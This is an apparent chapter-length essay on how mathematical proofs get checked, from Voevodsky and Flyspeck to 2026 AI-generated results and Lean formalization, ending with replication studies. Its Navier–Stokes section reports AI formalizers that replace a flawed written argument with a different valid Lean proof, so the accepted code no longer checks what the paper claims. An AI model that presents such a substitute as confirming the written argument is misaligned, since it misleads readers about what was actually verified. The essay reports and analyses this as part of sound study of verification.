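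A complete formal proof of the abc conjecture would convince even people who can't follow IUT. The conjecture takes a few lines to state, with definitions that any number theorist can check, so confirming that the formal statement matches it would not be a serious problem. A failed attempt would settle much less, because Mochizuki could reply that the formalizers had misunderstood him, as he replied to Scholze and Stix.

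### Voevodsky's fifteen years

In 1991 Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem that a certain kind of algebraic structure can represent every space, as far as properties that survive stretching and bending are concerned. In 1998 Carlos Simpson gave a counterexample, showing that the structures can't fully represent even an ordinary sphere. Unlike Mochizuki's critics, who named the step they doubted, Simpson didn't find the faulty step in the paper, so at the time the mistake could have been his.

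Voevodsky later said that he remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013. In Granville's slightly different account, Voevodsky took 15 years to acknowledge the error because he wanted to find out where his intuition had gone wrong. Either way, Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, had access to a published counterexample all that time.

Voevodsky observed that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and looks like arguments they know to be correct. He came to distrust himself on details too, and turned to proof assistants and to new foundations for mathematics that suit them.

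### How unusual these cases are

These cases are famous because the proofs were hard to check, so they can't show how long checking usually takes. Granville recently spent weeks refereeing a 104-page paper for a top journal, even though he trusted the authors enough not to check every detail. Even a sensational claim can pass review quickly. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, then almost unknown, submitted a breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers, and the journal accepted it about five weeks later.

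How long a proof stood is also a poor measure of the work that went into checking it. Kempe's proof stood for 11 years before someone published the error, but we don't know how many hours anyone spent looking for it. A list of discovered errors also can't include false proofs that everyone still believes.

### Can a proof be too long to survey?

Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem led philosophers to dispute what counts as a proof. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a mathematician must be able to survey a proof, meaning read and understand it from beginning to end. Nobody had done this with the computer's part of the proof, so he concluded that if mathematicians knew the theorem, they knew it partly through a kind of experiment.

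Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how we find out whether something is a proof, and doesn't affect whether it is one. A proof doesn't stop being valid because it grows too long for us to survey. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that people who calculate by hand also rely on the unproved assumption that they made no mistakes.

These replies weaken Tymoczko's definition, but they don't help anyone decide whether to believe a particular computer proof. Granville thinks some of the philosophers misunderstood the proof, and he attributes mathematicians' doubts to poor organization and documentation. He says no serious mathematician doubted the theorem after the 1996 version appeared, even though that version also depends on a computer. This is some evidence that the use of a computer was not the main reason for the doubts, although the 94 mathematicians in Weber and Czocher's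 study still disagreed about whether a computer-assisted argument was a proof.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a broader argument, also in 1979. As Kallel and El Louadi summarize it, a theorem becomes reliable because many people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it, generalize it and use it. The three argued against proving computer programs correct because such proofs are long, mechanical and unreadable, so they would never go through this process and nobody would have reason to believe them.

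In Granville's experience, mathematicians usually find errors in published results by applying them and getting something suspicious, and less often by checking the details more carefully. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim announced a major result on the gaps between primes, which prominent mathematicians praised in the press. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan developed the method further and found that it implied infinitely many gaps of 16 or less, which is close to the twin prime conjecture. This seemed too good to be true, so they traced it back to a lemma that Goldston and Yildirim had not yet fully proved, and found a counterexample to it.

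The process can also be slow. In the early 2000s Daniel Biss published a result in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals. Those who read it before publication had missed a fatal mistake in Proposition 4.5. Nikolai Mnev found it and quietly told Biss and other experts. Four years passed without a correction or retraction, and most readers had no way of knowing about the error. Mnev then published his objection himself because he worried that others would build on the result.

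The later success of proof assistants is strong evidence against De Millo and colleagues' pessimism about verifying programs. Besides Flyspeck and Gonthier's proof, researchers have produced a verified compiler for C and a verified operating system core. Hales and colleagues consider a formal proof in HOL Light more reliable "by orders of magnitude" than one that has passed ordinary peer review. They are not neutral, but their argument is good. Every HOL Light proof must pass through a kernel of a few hundred lines of code, which experts have examined closely and which has itself been formally proved correct.

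Many people have still read the kernel and the shared libraries, and each new proof benefits from their work. Something similar happens with Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics: researchers can't personally verify everything they need, so they rely on people they know and journals they trust. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that what mathematicians like most about it is being able to work with people they have never met. Social trust still matters in such a project, but contributors no longer have to take every proof on trust.

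### From the formal object to the thing meant

James Fetzer argued in 1988 that a proof about a program is about an abstract object, while the program runs on a physical machine, and no deduction can guarantee that the machine behaves like the abstraction. A proof assistant can't remove this gap. For example, in 1994 Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. A correct proof about a division program would not have changed the chip's output.

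In mathematics, the practical remedy for the hardware problem is to run the check again on different machines with different software. The gap between a formal statement and the question people had in mind is harder to close. Kallel and El Louadi explain why with a regress. Suppose you want a computer to check that a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q. The computer can only compare formal things, so you have to write Q formally, as S′. Now you need to know whether S′ means the same as Q, which is the problem you started with. At some point a person has to judge. That judgement may still be easy, and people don't have to repeat it for every theorem, because one well-examined definition can serve thousands of them.

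Flyspeck gives an idea of what the judgement involves. With balls of radius 1, its main theorem says:

For every packing, there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the balls have their centres within distance r of the origin.

Dividing by r³ turns the second term into c/r, which approaches zero as r grows. The density of the packing over all of space therefore can't exceed π/√18, as Kepler claimed. HOL Light doesn't check this step. Hales wanted a statement with as few concepts as possible, so he formalized a count of balls and left density out. This makes the theorem easier to read, but readers must connect it to the conjecture themselves.

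The order of the first two phrases also matters, because it allows a different c for each packing. For a packing of only 500 balls, the inequality holds automatically with c = 500, because cr² is already at least 500. The theorem therefore places no limit on how many balls fit into a container of a given size. A stronger theorem, with a single c for all packings, would set such a limit.

Scharf (2017), in *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"*, pointed out that the constant depended on the packing and reworked the argument to derive one that works for every packing. Hales gives its value as 24,373 and notes that a smaller one should be possible. The value is too large to be of much practical use, because the bound on density drops below 100% only when the container's radius exceeds about 94,000 times that of the balls.

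Kallel and El Louadi present this as the clearest documented case of a formal statement that departs from the intended one, which is too strong if the intended statement is the Kepler conjecture. Scharf says that the conjecture follows from the weaker version, which has a separate constant for each packing. Hales and colleagues had already stated in 2015 that they were formalizing that version, so the difference was not an overlooked error. But HOL Light would accept a correct proof of either version, so readers can't tell from half a million lines of verified code which one they need. They have to read the statement and know what they want to use it for.

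### Verifying and understanding

Poincaré, whose conjecture took a century to prove, compared following a proof to watching a game of chess. A spectator who knows the rules can confirm that every move is legal, but to understand the game they have to know why the player moved this piece and not another. Similarly, he thought, someone can verify every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order or what holds them together.

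The philosopher and mathematician Jeremy Avigad has developed this into an account of understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can fill in a missing detail or use the method on a new problem, which someone who has only verified it may not be able to do. For example, one way to prove that n is a multiple of 3 whenever n² is a multiple of 3 is to square numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and check that neither square is a multiple of 3. Someone could confirm every line of this proof without knowing how to adapt it to 5. A person who understands it can see that the remainders to check are now 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that their squares leave remainders of 1, 4, 4 and 1, none of which is 0.

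Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris argue that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it, so that each step has a purpose within some larger step. This would explain why the abilities Avigad describes tend to occur together, since a person who knows the purpose of a step can replace it with another that serves the same purpose. Avigad's account is easier to apply as a test, because an examiner can ask the person to work through a new case.

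A reader can understand a proof's plan even when the proof has an error. Kempe's plan was clear, and others used it a century later, but his proof was wrong. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, experts found his approach convincing before they had a manuscript. One part of the proof turned out to be flawed, and he needed Richard Taylor's help to repair it.

A proof can also be verified without anybody understanding it. In *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics*, Paulson (2023) admits that after checking a long proof line by line, he feels "no more enlightened than before". He has worked on proof assistants for decades and thinks a mathematician who learns the notation should be able to read their formal proofs without a computer. He adds that if machines ever find truly deep proofs, people will have to insist on intelligible justifications.

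People understand large computer proofs only in part. Many understand the plan of the Kepler proof, including why it needs the thousand inequalities, but probably nobody understands why each inequality is true, beyond having seen the computer confirm it. The check is enough to establish that the theorem is true, but it gives little help to a mathematician who hopes to solve a related problem.

In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they certified it a day after it was announced, and that Alpöge, who found the proof with an AI system, said he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. According to ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か*, he intends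 to rewrite the argument so that people can follow it.

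## AI-generated mathematics, code and research in 2026

In 2026, AI systems produced mathematics faster than people could read it. OpenAI announced results in May, August, September and October, and gave outsiders different materials each time. These differences help show what mathematicians can learn from a written argument, Lean code, or both.

### A counterexample that people rewrote

On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A 10 × 10 grid with spacing 1 has 180 such pairs. If the grid is shrunk until points a knight's move apart are at distance 1, it has 288. Most mathematicians expected rescaled grids to be essentially the best arrangement, which would mean that as n grows, the largest possible number of pairs eventually falls below every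 fixed power of n with an exponent above 1, such as n^1.001. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs stays above one such power.

On the same day Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted a shorter version of the argument, which they had verified themselves. As Kallel and El Louadi recount, the five also traced its main ideas to earlier papers. Sawin later supplied an explicit constant, and Gowers indicated that he would recommend the result for the *Annals of Mathematics*. The five presumably had the proof before the announcement, since they are unlikely to have read it, rewritten it and traced its ideas within hours, so we can't tell from the date how long their check took. Anyone who wants to repeat the check can start from their version, which was written by people for human readers.

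### Ten results with Lean code

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, this time with complete Lean proofs. The proofs contain no unproved steps and rely only on the three standard axioms of Lean's mathematical library. OpenAI also set them up so that a second, independent kernel could check them. Kallel and El Louadi consider this close to exemplary, but they point out that people who say a proof has been verified may mean any of three things:

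- *Valid derivation.* Every step follows, which a kernel can confirm at almost no cost.
- *Statement fidelity.* The formal statement matches the informal claim, which a person has to judge. This includes every definition that the statement uses.
- *Significance.* The result is new and matters to the field. Referees make a first guess, and the field may take years to decide.

A proof can be valid and still matter less than a later proof of the same fact. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, gives the example of Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's framework transformed algebra.

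Kallel and El Louadi measured the August files to find out how much work people still have to do to check statement fidelity. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1, so someone who checks only the statements can skip more than 99.7% of the code. But the twelve statement files contain 218 definitions of their own. The file on spherical codes has 60 and the one on Connes's rigidity conjecture has 22, while two others have three each. An auditor can rely on definitions from the shared library but has to compare each local one with its standard meaning. Kallel and El Louadi don't report how many of the 218 have a counterpart in the library, so it is unclear how many OpenAI could have avoided.

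An error in a local definition could have practical consequences. The closest vector problem asks which point of a regular lattice is nearest to a given point, and some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on problems of this kind being hard. OpenAI's file states a hardness theorem about this problem using 40 local definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and NP. If one of these definitions were wrong, the theorem could be valid but describe something no cryptographer uses. Kallel and El Louadi therefore want specialists to review such a statement before anyone relies on it.

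### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The fourth of the August results is a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, who proposed that a group of a certain kind can be recovered from an algebra built from it. The conjecture covers only infinite groups in which, for every element g except the identity, hgh⁻¹ takes infinitely many values as h runs through the group. The claimed counterexample, produced by OpenAI's model, is a pair of different groups with the same algebra.

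Within a day, someone published a critique, claiming to have traced the whole development and found that the groups fail this condition. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it. Others found an apparent error in the critique's group theory and noticed that its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some participants asked language models which side was right. As of 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi had found no public sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223-line statement and reported what it means.

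The dispute may be easier to settle than Kallel and El Louadi suggest. They report that the formal statement contains the contested condition in its standard form. If so, Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that used groups that don't satisfy it, and the critique can at most show that OpenAI's written account describes different groups from the Lean code. Any remaining doubts would concern other definitions, such as "property (T)", which the groups must also have and which concerns how a group can act on certain spaces. OpenAI's file considers only spaces at the same level as the group in Lean's hierarchy of types. Kallel and El Louadi say an expert should look at this, but they don't call it a mistake.

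By then, at least three independent machine-generated counterexamples to the same conjecture were circulating, from different laboratories. If any one of them is correct, the conjecture is false, even if OpenAI's counterexample is wrong.

Kallel and El Louadi's paper is a single preprint, and they take no position on the mathematics. They say the May and August results fared differently because too few people can judge a formal statement. But five well-known mathematicians were also willing to work on the May result, which was a single result on a famous problem that is easy to state. OpenAI's records label the August development "agent-reviewed", which suggests that no human expert checked the statements, though Kallel and El Louadi accept that the label doesn't prove this.

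### Navier–Stokes: a checked theorem and an unchecked paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether their solutions always stay smooth. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. This answers the versions of the official problem that allow such a force, but not the version without one, which most people have in mind.

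*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours and that formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. That is about a fifth of the time spent finding the proof, whereas Flyspeck, which formalized the Kepler conjecture, took more than twice as much labour as the original proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled" and that its evaluation would be unhurried. In late September independent mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page paper, partly to check that the Lean statement matched the claim.

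Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared parts of the paper with the Lean code. They begin with a much simpler case, the claim that the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a false proof in which p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and both factors are nonnegative. You can refute it by trying x = 0, where p(x) is 1 but the supposed factorization gives −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative there.

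They then asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write this argument as a Lean proof. It returned a valid proof that uses the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, and Lean correctly accepted the proof, but this did not confirm the original argument.

This can happen because an AI system that formalizes a proof typically revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, whether it translates, repairs or replaces the written argument. If the written argument can't be repaired, any proof that Lean accepts must be a replacement.

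#### Four derivatives or five

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one of the mismatches is in a bound on the solution of an auxiliary equation. The equation involves a function F that averages to zero on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. The solution is a function whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. The paper bounds this solution and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5.

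The extra derivative comes from an infinite sum. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, and |k| measures how rapidly the wave oscillates. Ignoring constants, the argument in the paper runs like this:

1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has a height of at most 1/|k|^(m+4).
2. Solving the equation can multiply the height by up to |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m.
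4. The result is at most 1/|k|³.

The number of pairs k at a distance of about r from the origin is proportional to r. Their contributions therefore add up to about r × 1/r³ = 1/r², and the sum of 1/r² over r = 1, 2, 3, … is finite. The Lean proof uses a sum with a fourth power instead of a third, so it requires the assumption of one more derivative.

By this reasoning, the written step looks sound, at least if the bound in step 2 holds. The mismatch doesn't expose an error, but it does mean that Lean checked a weaker estimate than the one in print. The weaker estimate was evidently enough for the final theorem, since F is smooth and always has another derivative.

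Bastounis and colleagues' second example is a bound on a term involving pressure. The paper bounds the term using one measure of the difference between two solutions, and relies on a known theorem that it cites. The bound in the Lean code also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and its proof doesn't use the theorem. Neither bound can directly replace the other.

#### What the mismatches establish

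Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they argue that it doesn't translate the written proof faithfully, so it gives no guarantee that the written proof is right. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

| Question | Who or what can answer it | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal theorem follow from Lean's axioms? | The kernel | Yes |
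| Is it the theorem that OpenAI announced? | People who compare the two statements | Bastounis and colleagues accept that it is; independent review was incomplete in September |
| Are the paper's estimates true as printed? | People who check the paper | The Lean code doesn't settle this |
| Does the written argument prove the theorem? | People who check the paper | The Lean code doesn't settle this |

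Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports much the same view from Hansen in November, that the code reflects a solution but the paper contains something else. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the machine-checked proof is hard to read, and the one written for readers still needs an ordinary referee. This makes little difference to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's estimates in a new proof can't assume that a machine has checked them.

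Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation of mathematical text is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program stops. This result applies to a method that must resolve every possible ambiguity. People can still compare one lemma with its translation, as Bastounis and colleagues did, although they describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

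On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that it withdrew three of them a day later. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

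These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. That figure includes only problems found within about a day, when few people could have read the texts, so it isn't an error rate. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts.

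About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to the same Infobae article. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that had no Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified results first.

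Even sorting the manuscripts takes expert time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who specializes in number theory and uses Lean, went through 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Other mathematicians were more enthusiastic. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who had produced one of the proofs would have received an instant Fields Medal (quoted in Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*).

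Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which number in the thousands by the company's account. The more failed attempts there are, the more chances the review has to accept a false proof. Suppose a model correctly solves 350 problems, and the company's review wrongly passes 1% of the failed attempts. If the model tried 1,000 problems, six or seven of the released results would be false, or about 2%, and if it tried 5,000, about 46 would be false, or nearly 12%. A Lean proof removes most of this risk, leaving mainly errors in the statement.

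A smaller test avoids the problem by fixing the questions in advance, so readers know what was tried and what failed. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the second round of First Proof, in which mathematicians supplied ten research problems they had already solved without ever posting the solutions online. Experts refereed the answers from four AI systems for correctness and clarity. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an answer that needed no more than minor revisions. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Ten problems are too few to give a precise success rate.

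### Yang–Mills: accepting a proof without understanding it

Yang–Mills theory is the set of equations behind physicists' account of electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Another Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence. At first it did not release the 1,147-page written proof or the Lean code, but gave them to a committee of five physicists it had set up. On the same day it did release the model's output for two other results, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be.

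The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI on publishing such results called for the proof's immediate release, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a critic's blog at Columbia University's mathematics department.

On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee's members had checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but still held back the written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". The referees of the Kepler conjecture, by contrast, understood the approach and believed the result but couldn't certify it.

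The committee's method is reasonable if the formal statement is the right one, which the critic disputes. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. Compactness arguments can show that a limit exists without showing much else about it. For example, any infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a subsequence that converges to some value, but this fact alone doesn't tell you which one. The critic argues that OpenAI's model proved existence only in this excluded sense.

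A kernel can't settle this, because the question is what Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten meant by "existence" when they wrote the problem description. Both have given some indication, as Jaffe sits on the committee and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". That counts against the critic's harsher conclusions, but doesn't show that the result meets the conditions in the official text.

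About a month after the announcement, the committee also released the written proof. In the next post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the critic describes the committee's assessments as mainly a check that the Lean code matches the claims stated in words. The manuscript also covers two other theories, including the theory of quarks, and the critic calls the assessments of those parts highly incomplete.

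An August result from Anthropic has been checked in more varied ways. A staff member with no mathematical training asked a model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model proved a weaker statement, that more than 66% of the zeros in question lie on the line that would contain all of them if the hypothesis were true, up from the previous record of about 42%. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that mathematicians read and condensed the argument, reviewers looked for specific gaps, and the proof was then formalized in Lean. Later, an independent proof by a different method gave the same bounds. This is close to a replication, because an error in the first argument would be unlikely to recur in the second.

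### When a proof reads too smoothly

Fields Medalist Terence Tao thinks that good writing can make a proof harder to learn from. He argues that when people write proofs, they usually leave traces of the parts they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Readers can use these traces to see where to slow down. A model that polishes the text may remove this "natural friction" along with the typos, so that hard and routine steps look equally easy.

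This would also make checking less efficient. A checker who can't test every step has to choose some, and choosing at random is a poor way to find a single false step. Visible signs of difficulty help the checker choose. Without them, the checker has to work out from the mathematics alone where an error is likely to be.

But friction marks the steps that the author found hard, and the mistake may be in a step they found easy. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem went wrong where he combined two colour swaps that each looked harmless. Tao also bases his argument on experience, including his own early struggles with Jean Bourgain's papers, not on an experiment. A simple experiment would be to give checkers rough and polished versions of the same flawed proofs and compare how many errors they find.

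Some of the October manuscripts were hard to understand, which is a more basic problem. In an article that the Australian Computer Society republished (ACS, 2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee writes that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. He said he would have put it in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor. Tao finds that AI-generated proofs often dwell on trivial points and pass quickly over the new idea, which may explain how a paper can have near-perfect grammar and still explain its argument poorly.

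Tao proposes that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has accepted it. Under that rule, a journal would have had to reject the Yang–Mills proof in November. The rule does more to ensure that people understand results than that the results are true, since if people have carefully checked the formal statement, being unable to explain the proof gives them little reason to doubt the theorem.

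### More research than anyone can review

Most research conclusions can't be checked by a program the way a formal proof can. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a field to work on, access to papers and computing tools, and a standing instruction to make real progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take the two of them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but unless they chose that part at random, this is weak evidence about the rest.

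They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Among those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. They still save time overall, but the survey can't show whether they check enough.

Kirgis and colleagues reported a less encouraging test in July. AI agents did all the engineering needed to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Those authors were unusually well placed to judge because they had already done the work themselves, an advantage that reviewers of a new result rarely have. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail.

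### Letting AI systems do the checking

If people can't keep up, AI systems might check one another's work. An and Xu (2026) describe a promising case in *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations*. They used QED, an open-source system in which separate agents plan, write and check a proof, to answer questions about how a substance spreads in a moving fluid. QED produced 66 candidate proofs without expert guidance, and its checking agent accepted 14, all of which an expert then confirmed. Using the AI models cost about $600, and the system took less than 36 hours.

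If the checking agent is reliable, it saved the expert from checking 52 of the 66 proofs. But being right about all 14 proofs it accepted is not enough to show that it is reliable. At the 95% level, that result is compatible with an error rate as high as 19% among accepted proofs. The 14 proofs were also on related questions, so they are weaker evidence than 14 independent cases would be. An and Xu don't report how many of the rejected proofs were correct. An is one of QED's developers.

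An and Xu asked QED to show that its bound was the best possible in one respect, but they note that it didn't fully understand the request. They left its argument in the published paper for completeness. Checking each line of a proof can't correct this kind of misunderstanding, and the person who asked the question is best placed to notice it.

Asking a chatbot for a verdict is quicker, but the verdict is harder to interpret. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about some of the October results, and it called at least one of the most prominent ones "a serious hallucination". OpenAI had released that result as the work of a different model, so at least one of its two models was wrong, though Lee's article doesn't establish which.

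GPT-6 Astra was more useful to Bastounis and colleagues. It pointed out the difference between four and five derivatives in a little over three minutes, and took about as long on the pressure bound. They had told the model they were concerned about those passages, which may be partly why it looked for a discrepancy. But it gave the relevant lines of code and the exponents, which a person can compare with the paper, whereas someone given only the verdict "hallucination" still has to do the whole check.

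*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a five-week project in which Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed a small team of AI agents run on consumer subscriptions. The agents wrote more than 320,000 lines of Lean mathematics, as well as a compiler and a processor design. Hickey relied on Lean's kernel, rather than any model's opinion, to check the proofs. He read none of them himself, so that he could concentrate on statements and design decisions.

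To make the statements easier to read, Hickey's agents also write simplified versions and prove in Lean that each original implies its simplified version. A simplified version may be weaker than what the agents proved but can't be stronger, so it won't overstate the result to a reader who understands the definitions that remain. This doesn't ensure that the agents proved what Hickey wanted. He tries to address that by writing down his requirements in ordinary language before the work starts and having agents search them for gaps.

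The project's records show that many errors can arise around valid proofs. By 20 July, two weeks after Hickey's team began, their log of caught errors had reached number 256, with one number skipped. The errors included measurements applied too broadly, outdated citations and problems with statements. No incorrect proof entered the record, as one would expect if the kernel works. The log doesn't count errors that everyone missed.

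Hickey's method also took a lot of his time. Over almost five days near the end, he was engaged for about 37 of the 117 total hours, which include nights. He is an expert reporting on his own project, so the figure may be a poor guide to how much time others would need.

Lean checked only part of the hardware. In the first version that Hickey submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from designs that the kernel had checked, and agents wrote the code for the rest directly. For the later steps towards a physical layout, Hickey used programs that search for an input on which two versions of a circuit behave differently. The three checkers in this chain gave conflicting results twice, and the agents had to reconcile them. Nobody has tested a finished chip, because the manufacturer doesn't expect to deliver one until May 2027.

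## Replication studies and re-run measurements of AI systems

Even a reader who follows every sentence in the report of an experiment and finds no mistakes won't know whether the result would come out the same way again until someone repeats the experiment.

### Repeating 274 findings

In 2019, according to The New York Times (2026), researchers began SCORE, a project funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. It was meant to test whether people or machines could predict which published findings would hold up. To judge the predictions, the researchers had to find out which findings did hold up. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports teams' attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers.

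The researchers started with a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in well-known journals in six fields, from economics to psychology. They took 1,500 of these as candidates and looked for teams with the expertise and resources to repeat them. Teams began work on 198 papers and finished 164. This last stage was not random, so the sample may contain too few studies that are expensive to repeat.

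Each team used the original materials where it could get them, and either collected new data or found existing data that the original authors had not used. Independent reviewers and, if willing, one of the original authors criticized the team's plan beforehand. The team then registered the plan, which made it harder to adjust the analysis after seeing the results.

By the main measure, a replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. A result is conventionally called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Replications succeeded for 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%), or 49.3% when each paper counts once. About 40% of papers showed no significant effect in the replication, and nearly 10% showed a significant effect with a different pattern. An earlier project, *Estimating the reproducibility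 of psychological science* (2015), repeated 100 psychology studies and found significant results in 36% of the replications, compared with 97% of the originals.

Effects were also smaller in the SCORE replications, where the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so that share fell from about 6% to about 1%. Readers of the original papers could not have seen this from the text. An initial analysis of the SCORE data found only modest correlations between replication outcomes and other indicators of a paper's credibility.

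Replication can take a lot of data, people and time. The median original study had 206 participants or other observations, while the median replication had 545. The whole programme, which also tested whether other teams could reproduce published analyses, involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The results came out about seven years after the programme began.

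### What a failed replication shows

Tyner and colleagues calculated 13 measures of success, and the share of papers that succeeded ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most generous measure pools the original and new data and tests whether the combined effect is significant. Every original result was positive, so pooling favours success. The strictest measure requires the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error, so a replication can fail even if the new effect is larger than the original.

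A replication can fail because the original claim is false, or because the replicators were unlucky, made a mistake or changed something that mattered. Tyner and colleagues give the example of repeating a 2009 American study that used Barack Obama to test how people respond to a president. The replicators could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. Each choice assumes something about why the original effect occurred, and that assumption may be wrong.

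Replications miss real effects by chance more often than a reader might conclude from the project's figures. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the original paper. But published effects tend to be too large, because a small study reaches significance only if it finds a large effect. With 206 participants, a correlation has to be at least 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, every study of that size that finds a significant positive effect overstates it.

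A replication with 545 participants would almost never miss a correlation of 0.25, but it would miss one of 0.10 about 35% of the time. Suppose the correlation was equally likely beforehand to be 0.10 or zero. A failed replication would lower the probability that it was 0.10 to only about 27%, while a successful one would raise it to about 96%.

López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that at typical sample sizes the 13 measures can't reliably show whether a replication succeeded from one original study and one replication. The paper also combined each original with its replication, using methods that correct for exaggeration in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication's effect than to the original's, but the methods still rejected the hypothesis of no effect for 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs. Many of the claims may therefore be right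 about the direction of an effect but wrong about its size.

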